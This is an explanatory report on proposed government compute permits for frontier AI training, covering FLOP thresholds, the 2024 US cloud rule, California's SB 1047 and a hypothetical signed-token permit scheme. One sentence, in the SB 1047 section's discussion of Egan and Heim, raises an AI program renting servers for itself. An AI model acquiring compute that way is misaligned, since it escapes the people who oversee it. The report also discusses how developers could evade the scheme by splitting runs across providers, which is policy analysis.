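# Government Permits That Compute Providers Check Before Renting Out Capacity for Frontier AI Training

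## Large training runs, rented compute and what a permit check adds

A compute permit is a government authorization that an AI developer would have to show before a provider could rent it more than a set amount of computing power. Such permits have only been proposed so far, and the closest existing law is a US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips. The idea depends on the fact that each of the largest AI models is trained in a single very large computation, which the developer often runs on another company's machines.

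A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT can have trillions of them. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual next word, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, then repeats with the next batch. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Developers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and give the size of a run as a total, such as 10^26 FLOP. "Compute" means both this work and the chips that do it.

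The total compute used in a training run is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

### What 10^26 FLOP takes

Several laws draw a line at 10^26 FLOP. To see what that means in hardware, take a chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, and suppose that training uses 40% of that speed on average:

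10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

The training run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 7,900 years on one chip. Finishing in a hundred days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) would require 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6), or about 29,000 chips. A hundred days is realistic, since Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the training of GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days.

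The 40% utilization figure is the least certain number in the calculation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training can use 40 to 70% of a chip's arithmetic units. Smaller projects do worse. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training a model with only 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP reached 21% of peak speed in the main phase and as little as 8% in a later one. At 21%, the number of chips needed nearly doubles, to about 55,000. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. Using its shorter run and lower utilization would bring the estimate above to about 38,000 chips. The rest of the gap comes from the lower peak speed per chip that its figures imply, around 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

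A large run needs fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia has trained a model on 12,288 of its GB300 chips at about 1.06 × 10^15 FLOP per second each, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). That is the speed achieved, which already accounts for idle capacity. At that pace, a cluster of this size would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 89 days. Speed also depends on the job, and it fell from 1,258 to 883 trillion FLOP per second per chip when Nvidia lengthened the passages the model processes at once. So a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly a hundred days can take 11,000 chips or 60,000, and a provider who knows only how many chips a customer has, and for how long, can make only a rough estimate of the run's size.

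Developers use so many chips at once partly because of memory. As Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) explains, the models often do not fit into one chip or one server, so developers spread them over many and need fast networks to connect the parts. Developers also need to finish quickly, because chips and training methods keep improving and a run that takes too long ends up behind one that started later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, with a range of 6 to 14 months. At nine months, the calculation above still gives about 11,000 chips, or about 4,000 of the GB300s, and an order that large would not go unnoticed. But this limit is economic, and a developer hiding from a regulator might accept a slower run.

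*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) puts the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million, ten times the price of a 10^25 run, excluding staff and experiments. One attraction of using compute as a regulatory trigger is that the duty falls on companies that can spend such sums. As compute gets cheaper, however, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year. The largest known run by mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

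### Who owns the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge amounts of hardware. SpaceX, whose AI arm trains the Grok models, uses its own data centers and also rents out part of them to customers including Anthropic and Google.

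According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller, newer companies called "neoclouds" mostly rent out AI chips. Compute can pass through several companies before it reaches a developer. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Microsoft takes capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. In such cases, a rule requiring "the provider" to check a permit would have to specify whether that was the neocloud or the company reselling its capacity.

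A permit check would also have to deal with companies that use their own compute. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that providers identify their large customers and suggests that this duty might extend to firms using their compute internally. Heim and colleagues also argue that a technology company should not be exempt because it calls its usage internal. They warn that a provider with a stake in the developer has a strong reason to go along with false reports, and they want outside scrutiny in such cases.

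Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 29,000 chips in the worked example of a 10^26 FLOP run are less than 2% of that. A customer with that much capacity already under contract can start such a run without ordering more chips, so a check that happens only when the customer signs the lease would miss it.

### The thresholds now in law

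Legislators have used training compute as a measure mainly because floating-point operations (FLOP) can be counted without a theory of machine intelligence, and a developer can estimate the total before the run begins. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is an imperfect indicator of danger, because better algorithms can produce a capable model with less of it. They would use a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold, at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

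The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds in force, at 10^25 FLOP. A developer above it must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European AI Office can also apply these duties to individual smaller models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), every developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use 10^26 FLOP. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, goes furthest.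 From January 2028, large developers must hire independent auditors every year and publish a summary of the findings, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

None of these laws requires a permit. A developer in California can start a run of any size, and the report on the model falls due when the model comes out. Washington has not gone further: an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, if they wish. Nor do the laws give the owners of the chips anything to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes on frontier AI, and only one of them put duties on compute providers: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The same study counts three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and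 10^26. (It also describes FLOP as a rate per second, a common slip. The thresholds are totals.)

Proposals for international agreements are stricter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys eight, and the four that name FLOP levels would ban training above thresholds between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Three of those four would also require licensing or monitoring from a lower threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in two proposals and 10^22 in the third. The 10^22 threshold would cover EngGPT2, which was trained with 1/175 of the compute that defines the EU's upper tier.

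### Three questions for a provider

A government could have compute providers ask customers who they are, what they will run, and whether a government has approved the run. People often discuss these questions together, but each requires different evidence.

The identity check, or know-your-customer check, establishes who the customer is and who owns it. Providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses they log in from. Heim and colleagues point out that customers can falsify much of this. They suggest that providers might use the more thorough methods of banks for the few customers who rent at frontier scale, such as commissioning reports on a company's ultimate owners. Even a perfect identity check would not show what a respectable customer does with the chips.

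The workload check covers the size and kind of job. Size is easier to check. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of use, all from billing records that a customer can hardly tamper with, to estimate the largest run the rental could hold. This requires no access to the customer's code or data, but it doesn't show how the customer used the chips. The same chips could train one large model, train several small ones or answer chatbot users' questions. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. A provider that required a permit for every rental big enough to hold a 10^26 run would therefore require one from many customers who weren't doing such a run.

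Telling kinds of AI jobs apart is harder. Large training runs have a recognizable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who trained software on records of such activity and sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy. They caution that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that an error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. A customer could also alter the pattern to disguise a run, though this would probably slow it down. A provider cannot see finer details, such as which data went into the training, unless it reads the customer's files.

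Run approval is a government's permission for a particular training run, and a compute permit is proof of that approval. In the basic form that Heim and colleagues describe, the law could forbid providers to supply compute for training above a threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained the relevant approval. A developer that only has to give notice can do so and begin training, whereas an official can refuse approval. When they wrote in 2024, no explicit US authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might later misuse. They offered the scheme as a subject for debate rather than a finished plan.

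With run approval, the state, rather than the cloud provider, decides whether a customer's model is safe to train, a question the provider has neither the information nor the standing to answer. The provider only compares the customer's order with the permit. That comparison is only as reliable as the other two checks, which confirm that the customer is the company named on the permit and count the compute it uses. Without that count, a permit for 2 × 10^26 FLOP does not limit the size of the run.

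Permits bring four difficulties. First, a customer may present a forged permit, a risk that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) highlights for licences built into chips. A cryptographic signature would let a machine detect the forgery, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains for the same kind of licence. Second, a developer may split a run among orders, accounts or providers so that each part stays under the threshold, much as money launderers break up deposits to avoid a bank's automatic reports. Third, the developer may rent from a provider in a country that requires no permit, which is easy when customers reach the chips over a network. Fourth, an authority has to review and decide applications in time, while Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise to between tens and hundreds by 2030.

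## The 2024 US cloud rule and California's SB 1047: checking who the customer is

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies, and in August California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047. Both would have required compute providers to establish who each customer was and, for the largest jobs, to ask or report what the customer was training. Neither became law, and neither would have made anyone wait for government approval. But their drafters had to decide some of the same things that the designers of a permit scheme would, such as which company in a chain of resellers does the checking.

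### Why check at the provider

Egan and Heim had argued for such a duty in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They began with a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals because they thought a ban would take business away from American companies and push China to build up its own supply.

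They argued that rental gives a government finer control than sale, because a provider can cut off a rental at any moment, while an exported chip can't be recalled. A provider's billing records also show when a customer is approaching frontier scale. They proposed a threshold near the compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, with warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of it. They also proposed cutting off any customer who crossed the threshold without having passed the check. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either a small fraction of such amounts or far more. In a footnote, they noted that developers experiment and start over, so the compute they rent can be two to four times what the final run uses. A count of chip-hours could therefore put a customer over the threshold even if the final run used only a quarter of that compute.

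Above the threshold, the provider would check customers much as a bank does. It would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth date, nationality and government identity number of owners and key staff, then compare these with official registers. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for and watch for use that did not fit the answer. It would also tell the government about customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, such as one with unexplained funding. Egan and Heim note that the check would also help by confirming that the customer is a legal entity and not an AI program renting servers for itself.

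Customer checks at banks have a mixed record. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low until they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. By 2022 American financial firms were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim expected a compute scheme to be much less burdensome, since only a few customers of a few large providers would reach the threshold.

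### The proposed cloud rule of January 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also issues export licences. It mainly targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators catch up. The proposal was meant to carry out two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large models.

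The identity checks had no compute threshold. Every American company that rents out processing, storage or networks would have needed a written "customer identification program" covering all accounts, from free trials to leases of 30,000 chips. The provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and record the IP addresses the customer logged in from. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who held at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control. Providers could have chosen how to verify this information, as long as their method gave them a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. BIS did not ask for national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to check. Egan and Heim's proposal would have required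 them, but from a much smaller group of customers.

Each program also had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use, and certify the program to the department every year. Once a provider had determined that the customer and all its owners were American, the remaining requirements did not apply.

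The rule treated an American reseller as a provider in its own right. BIS could not easily reach foreign resellers, so it worked through their American suppliers. A supplier had to make the reseller run an equivalent program and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the reseller did not fix its failings, the supplier had to end the relationship within 30 days. In one of the rule's examples, a company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a building owned by someone else. The company that made the deal has to report it, and the building's owner does not. A permit rule could likewise put the check on whoever contracts with the customer. But BIS did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as providers, after several commenters objected that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A training run at an American cloud company's overseas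 subsidiary could therefore have fallen outside the rule.

The rule's training report came closest to a permit requirement. A provider would have to tell BIS within 15 days when it had "knowledge" of a deal that resulted, or could result, in a foreign customer training a model of concern. Knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately not asking. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its models' parameters and any unauthorized access to them in the past four years. The rule did not specify a size for a model of concern. BIS planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of compute, and to revise them as the technology changed.

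Providers had 15 days to report, counted from the deal or from when they learned its purpose. A report on a lease signed months ahead would reach BIS before the training run, while a report on a job that grew unexpectedly would arrive during it. In either case, the customer did not have to wait for BIS. BIS could ask follow-up questions or review the deal under its older powers over foreign technology transactions. The Secretary of Commerce could also bar a foreign person, or customers in a whole country, from American cloud accounts after finding that people there used such accounts for hacking. But the rule did not require anyone to assess a model before its training began.

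The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $70 million rental, roughly the price of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run, the maximum would be $140 million.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS could identify about 25 firms that the rule clearly covered, but did not know how many of the country's 1,812 telecommunications resellers also resold cloud services. For the upper figure, BIS assumed that all of them did. It estimated that an employee would need about 20 minutes to check one foreign customer and about the same to file one training report.

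BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposed training-report requirement lost its legal basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. The identity checks rest on Trump's 2021 order, so BIS could in principle revive them. It has since included customer checks in a 2026 export rule.

### What SB 1047 required of a computing cluster

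SB 1047 made no distinction between American and foreign customers. The bill, in full the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put most of its duties on developers, but one section covered anyone operating a "computing cluster". That section applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", meaning one above the bill's size and cost thresholds.

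The operator then had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Before each further job of that size, the operator had to validate this information and repeat the assessment. It also had to log IP addresses and times of access, keep its records for seven years and show them to the state Attorney General on request. An analysis for the California State Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements. An earlier draft of the bill required operators to assess whether the customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, and the final text changed this to "train".

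The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The section did not specify when it should do so. Developers had to write down the conditions under which they would shut down their own models, but operators had no such duty. If an operator broke the rules, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

The definitions made the section narrower than it looks. Training a covered model from scratch took more than 10^26 operations and also more than $100 million of compute at market prices. At $70 million per 10^26, a run had to reach about 1.4 × 10^26 before it counted. A computing cluster was a set of machines on a fast network with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second:

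10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips of the H100 class

A hundred-day run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP needs only about 41,000 such chips at 40% utilization. A provider with a single site of that size could have hosted a covered model without having any duties under the bill. The bill did not specify the precision of the arithmetic, and such chips do low-precision operations about twice as fast. Counting those operations would lower the threshold to 50,000 chips, which is still more than the run requires. The large cloud companies would probably have been covered through their biggest sites, but many of the smaller neoclouds would not.

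SB 1047 set a penalty of up to $50,000 for an operator's first violation, or 0.05% of the cost of the cheapest training job it covered. It capped total fines for related violations at $10 million.

The bill also did not connect the developer's duties to the operator's. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. The operator had to find out whether the customer meant to train a covered model, but did not have to ask whether the customer had sent in the protocol. Requiring that question would have made the section resemble a permit check, although the operator would still have been checking for a filing rather than an approval, because the bill did not require the Attorney General to approve a protocol before training.

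Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks, and warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also quotes his objection that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

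These are objections to the threshold. Newsom's full veto message, which the blogger thezvi reprints with comments in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, mentions compute providers only when summarizing the bill. Yet SB 53, the successor that Newsom signed in 2025, kept the compute threshold and dropped the providers' duties.

### A verified customer and a run that nobody reviewed

A hypothetical developer, incorporated in Delaware with American owners and good credit, rents 50,000 H100-class chips for 100 days from a large American cloud provider. At 40% utilization, the chips can perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and the developer openly states that it will use all of it on one model. That model may turn out to be very good at breaking into computer systems, but nobody can be sure until it exists.

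If an American company rented capacity to train a covered model, the 2024 cloud rule would require the provider only to establish that the customer was American, with no report to BIS. Under SB 1047, the provider would record the company's name, bank details and purpose, including its plan to train a covered model, and keep the record for seven years. The developer would send its protocol to the Attorney General and could begin training the same day. Under the Egan and Heim scheme, the provider would look more closely at the company's directors and owners, and find nothing. It might report the order to the government if it was much larger than usual for a frontier model, which Egan and Heim list among the signs of high risk. In each case the provider would have met its obligations, and the run could start without any authority having reviewed it. If the developer were French, BIS would receive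 a report under the cloud rule with the size and dates of the run, but would not have to act on it.

This example is close to the normal case, because the few developers that train models of that size are already well known. Identity checks work against customers with something to hide, such as a front company for a sanctioned laboratory, but they do little about a danger that comes from the model itself, whoever trains it.

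In 2023 leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety and security. Egan and Heim suggested that if the government made these mandatory, providers could check that a customer was complying before granting access. This would go beyond checking identity, but it isn't clear how a customer would prove compliance. A signed statement from the customer proves little, and the provider is badly placed to audit safety practices itself. If an authority did the audit and gave the developer a certificate to show, the provider would no longer have to judge, and the certificate would in effect be a compute permit.

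### The case for stopping at identity

Privacy is one reason to stop at identity checks. For an identity check, a company submits documents that its bank already has, and the provider adds the chip-hours from its own billing records. A permit covers a particular training run, so someone has to compare the run with the permit, and the provider may have to look more closely at what the customer is doing. Cloud companies sell privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. SB 1047 let operators avoid collecting personal information, for instance by having a corporate customer give a company contact instead of a named individual.

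I'm not sure the privacy argument holds up, though, once an identity rule comes with a training report.

The 2024 rule would have required the provider to pass on details of the customer's security failures over the past four years. Under a permit scheme, the developer could give those details only to the authority and show the provider only the result. The provider would then learn less and the state more, so the choice between the two approaches depends partly on whether a developer would rather trust the provider or the state with its secrets.

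Identity checks also cost less than permits, mainly because they cause little delay. A check takes twenty minutes of an employee's time, while a permit decision can hold up a training run. At a rent of $70 million for a hundred days, a month's wait with the chips already on hire would cost about $21 million. A developer could avoid most of that by applying before it signed the lease, but it would then have to settle the size and timing of the run earlier than it might like. The government would also spend little on identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected to spend $409,200 on reviewing 500 notifications, but it lists two officials working ten hours each per notification at $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1,023,000. Even the higher figure amounts to about five people working for a year.

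The objection to a state veto over research is harder to answer. Newsom's complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk applies to any scheme with a FLOP threshold, but mistakes do more harm under some schemes than others. A developer whose harmless project triggers an identity check fills in some forms, whereas under a permit rule an official may stop the research based on a plan, before there is a model to test. The official might favour established companies or refuse an applicant for political reasons, and the applicant could hardly prove that a model it never trained would have been safe.

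Identity rules still leave room for such abuse. Under the 2024 proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have shut out customers from a whole country for up to a year, with extensions. Egan and Heim would let the government order a provider to cut off anyone who violated their scheme. But in both cases the government must first find that somebody misused the service or broke a rule, while a permit applicant must satisfy the government before doing anything. The Delaware developer has broken no rule, so a scheme that checks only identity gives officials no grounds to hold up its run.

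## A permit followed from application to allocation

This example is hypothetical, and some of its steps are guesses at how an ordinary licensing office would work, because the published proposals mostly describe parts of a procedure. In the example, a law requires a permit for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train one model. It will do the main training at one cloud company, Provider A, with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and then refine the model at another, Provider B, with 3 × 10^25. At 40% utilization, this would take about 29,000 H100-class chips for 90 days at Provider A and the same number for 30 days at Provider B.

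Neither order reaches the threshold. If each provider checked only its own records, both would rent out the chips without asking for a permit.

### What counts toward the total

Whether the developer needs a permit depends on whether the fine-tuning at Provider B counts toward the run's training compute. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that President Biden's order left unclear whether fine-tuning counts, while the EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. If it doesn't count, the developer's run is 9 × 10^25 FLOP and needs no permit.

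Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that fine-tuning with around 14.4% improves a language model's performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. The developer's second stage is 33% of its first, so it would count. But any such cutoff leaves a gap just below it, so with fine-tuning at 14%, the same model would reach 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP without a permit. The hypothetical law uses a simpler rule and adds up the compute from every stage, including restarts of the run but not the smaller experiments that come before it.

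### The application

The developer applies before it signs either lease. It gives the size of the run, the data centers, the dates and a safety plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies give the government similar information. They would notify it before a frontier run, describe their physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. The new model can't be tested before it exists, so the developer can submit the results for its previous model and a plan for the new one, setting out the tests it will run at various points in training and the results that would make it stop.

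Officials review the application, which could take days or months depending on how many reviewers the authority has. Approving the company separately could make this faster. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Robert Trager and others to license firms to train above a threshold and have compute providers turn away unlicensed ones. A provider would then only have to check whether a firm is on a list. But such a licence would leave the firm free to train whatever it likes. An authority could use both licences and permits, reviewing the company's security and staff for the licence and only the training plan for each new run's permit.

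### The token and its signature

Once the officials approve the run, the authority issues an authorization token, a small file that the developer passes to its providers.

| Field | Content in the hypothetical case | What the provider compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | A number the authority uses once | The revocation list and the central register |
| Holder | The developer's legal name and company number | The customer the provider has verified |
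| Run | A reference to the approved application | The purpose stated in the order |
| Allowance | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | The balance left in the register |
| Providers | A, up to 9 × 10^25; B, up to 3 × 10^25 | Its own name and the size of the order |
| Expiry | 150 days after issue | The dates of the lease |
| Signature | A long number calculated by the authority | The authority's public key |

The signature makes the file hard to fake. The authority generates two related, very large numbers. It keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Anyone who has the private key can work out the public key, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. To sign a token, the authority's computer first reduces the text to a short number called a hash, which changes completely if a single character of the text changes. It then combines the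 hash with the private key to produce the signature.

Provider A's computer recalculates the hash from the text it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. If somebody has changed the allowance from 1.2 to 2.2 × 10^26, or moved the expiry date by a day, the test fails. The check takes a fraction of a second, and Provider A doesn't have to contact the authority.

Common signature schemes are designed so that the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38. That is almost three trillion times the number of operations in the training run the token covers. A large quantum computer would break the older schemes, and the US standards agency published replacements in 2024. A forger needs little more than an image editor to fake a scanned certificate, and US government investigators have tested suppliers of radioactive material with false licences.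 Suppliers of controlled drugs in the United States already accept digitally signed orders.

The provider has to be sure it holds the authority's real public key, because anyone who could replace that key with their own could sign tokens that pass. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences that the chip itself reads, with the key stored in memory that nobody can modify. A cloud company would need a similar safeguard in its ordering system.

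### Checking, deducting and changing the permit

A valid signature shows that the authority issued the token at some point. To check whether the token is still good, Provider A looks up its serial number on a revocation list, which the authority signs and dates so that nobody can pass off an old copy as current. Provider A then checks that the token's holder is the customer whose identity it has verified, and that the order is within the limit on Provider A's own row.

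Provider A then checks the central register, where the authority records how much of each allowance is left. The token is a file that the developer can copy, so without the register both providers could see an unused allowance of 1.2 × 10^26 and each supply all of it. Provider A therefore reserves 9 × 10^25 before it hands over any chips, which leaves 3 × 10^25 for Provider B. Hotels do much the same when they block an amount on a guest's card at check-in and charge the actual bill later.

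Actual use is harder to work out for compute. Heim and colleagues distinguish between a theoretical estimate, which applies an assumed rate of use to billing records, and an empirical estimate based on measurements. At top speed, Provider A's 29,000 chips could do about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the register deducted compute at that rate, the developer would use up its share on the 36th day, with most of its training still to do. If the register assumed 40% of top speed, the deduction would match the plan, but a developer that ran its chips at 60% would exceed its allowance by half without the register showing it.

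Measurement would settle most of this. Chips have built-in counters for executed instructions, and a provider can also estimate the work from data flow to and from a chip's memory. Power consumption helps too, although Heim and colleagues warn that it doesn't rise in simple proportion to the work done. They add that even a measured total is an upper limit for the run, because some operations may belong to other jobs on the same chips. A workable rule might be to reserve compute at the assumed rate and correct the balance weekly from the counters, as long as both providers use the same method.

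Suppose the model is still improving on day 60 and the developer wants another 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It applies for an amendment. If the authority agrees, it issues a new token for 1.6 × 10^26 and puts the old serial number on the revocation list. If the authority hasn't decided by day 90, the developer will have no allowance left for the main training at Provider A. Heim and colleagues suggest that pausing runs that exceed their approval could be desirable. Developers save the state of a model at regular intervals, so a pause loses little work, but at $70 million for a hundred days the idle chips cost about $700,000 a day. The authority could allow a margin of, say, 10% while it considers an amendment, but developers would then probably treat 110% as the limit.

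A renewal is simpler. If Provider A delivers the chips two months late, the developer asks for a new expiry date, and the rest of the token stays the same.

The most serious step the authority can take is to withdraw a permit. It might do so after a theft of the model's parameters, or after a test result that the developer had named in advance as a reason to stop. The authority puts the permit's serial number on the revocation list, and providers, which check the list daily, shut down the run. Alternatively, the authority could issue tokens that last a week and refuse to renew them when it withdraws a permit. Providers would then not need a current list, but an outage at the authority would stop every run in the country within days.

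Either way, whoever controls the list can halt a competitor's or an opponent's training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Heim and colleagues would add an appeals process. An appeal against a shutdown has to be decided quickly to be of any use, because delay is expensive.

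### What can go wrong with a valid signature

A developer can get a genuine token with a false application, because the signature guarantees only that the text hasn't changed since the authority signed it. The authority can check some of the application independently, for instance by asking both providers whether they have the sites and chips the developer lists, but it can hardly check the developer's intentions.

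Anyone who obtained the authority's private key could sign tokens that would pass every provider's signature check. The authority would therefore keep the key in a device that signs files but never releases the key, and would require two officials to operate it. Providers could still detect a forged token, because its serial number wouldn't be in the register. An intruder would need access to both the key and the register to get past these checks, so it makes sense to have different people run them on different systems. After a theft, the authority would have to publish a new public key and reissue every live token, which is manageable while there are a few dozen runs a year.

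A genuine token can also end up with someone other than its holder, so the provider compares the holder with the verified customer. This comparison fails if somebody deceives the identity check. Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to use AI to generate convincing photographs of false identity cards, and think the same might become possible for business documents. The authority could make a stolen copy useless by putting the developer's public key in the token and requiring the developer to sign each order with the matching private key. This would not stop a holder from knowingly letting another company use its chips.

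The last weakness is that a provider may not check for permits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that all methods of this kind depend on providers cooperating with the authorities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect providers' customer records, usage logs and system settings. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, and possibly licences for the providers themselves. An inspector could also compare what a provider reports with what its machines can do. If a company owns 100,000 chips and draws enough electricity to run them all, but accounts for the use of only 40,000, the inspector could ask what the other 60,000 are doing.

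*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this comparison "compute accounting" and describes a stricter version. A developer would produce a verifiable receipt for each job in its data centers, and show that no job contributed to a run above the threshold and that the jobs together add up to the centers' full capacity. This would suit developers that own their chips and so have no separate provider to check them. The method requires hardware that can issue trustworthy receipts.

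### Four orders of 3 × 10^25

The developer in this case applied for a permit. Another developer could avoid applying by placing four orders of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, each with a different provider. Each provider would see an order at 30% of the 10^26 threshold and supply the chips, although the total, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, is above it. The orders would also be too small to trigger the warnings that Egan and Heim propose at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

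Heim and colleagues thought the threshold would discourage developers from splitting a run among providers. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were slightly above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers with enough capacity and would have to deal with all of them unnoticed. The argument is good for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but a run of 1.2 × 10^26 needs only two providers. Models above 10^26 FLOP now exist, and six orders, each below the threshold, would add up to the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

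A provider can catch some split runs by checking an order's computing speed as well as its volume, which Heim and colleagues also recommend. If the developer moves a run from one provider to the next, each provider supplies a large cluster for a short time. Provider B's 29,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, so a rule about speed would catch the order even though it lasts only 30 days. But if the four orders run side by side over 120 days, each needs only about 7,200 chips, which would take more than a year to reach the threshold, so the rule would miss all of them.

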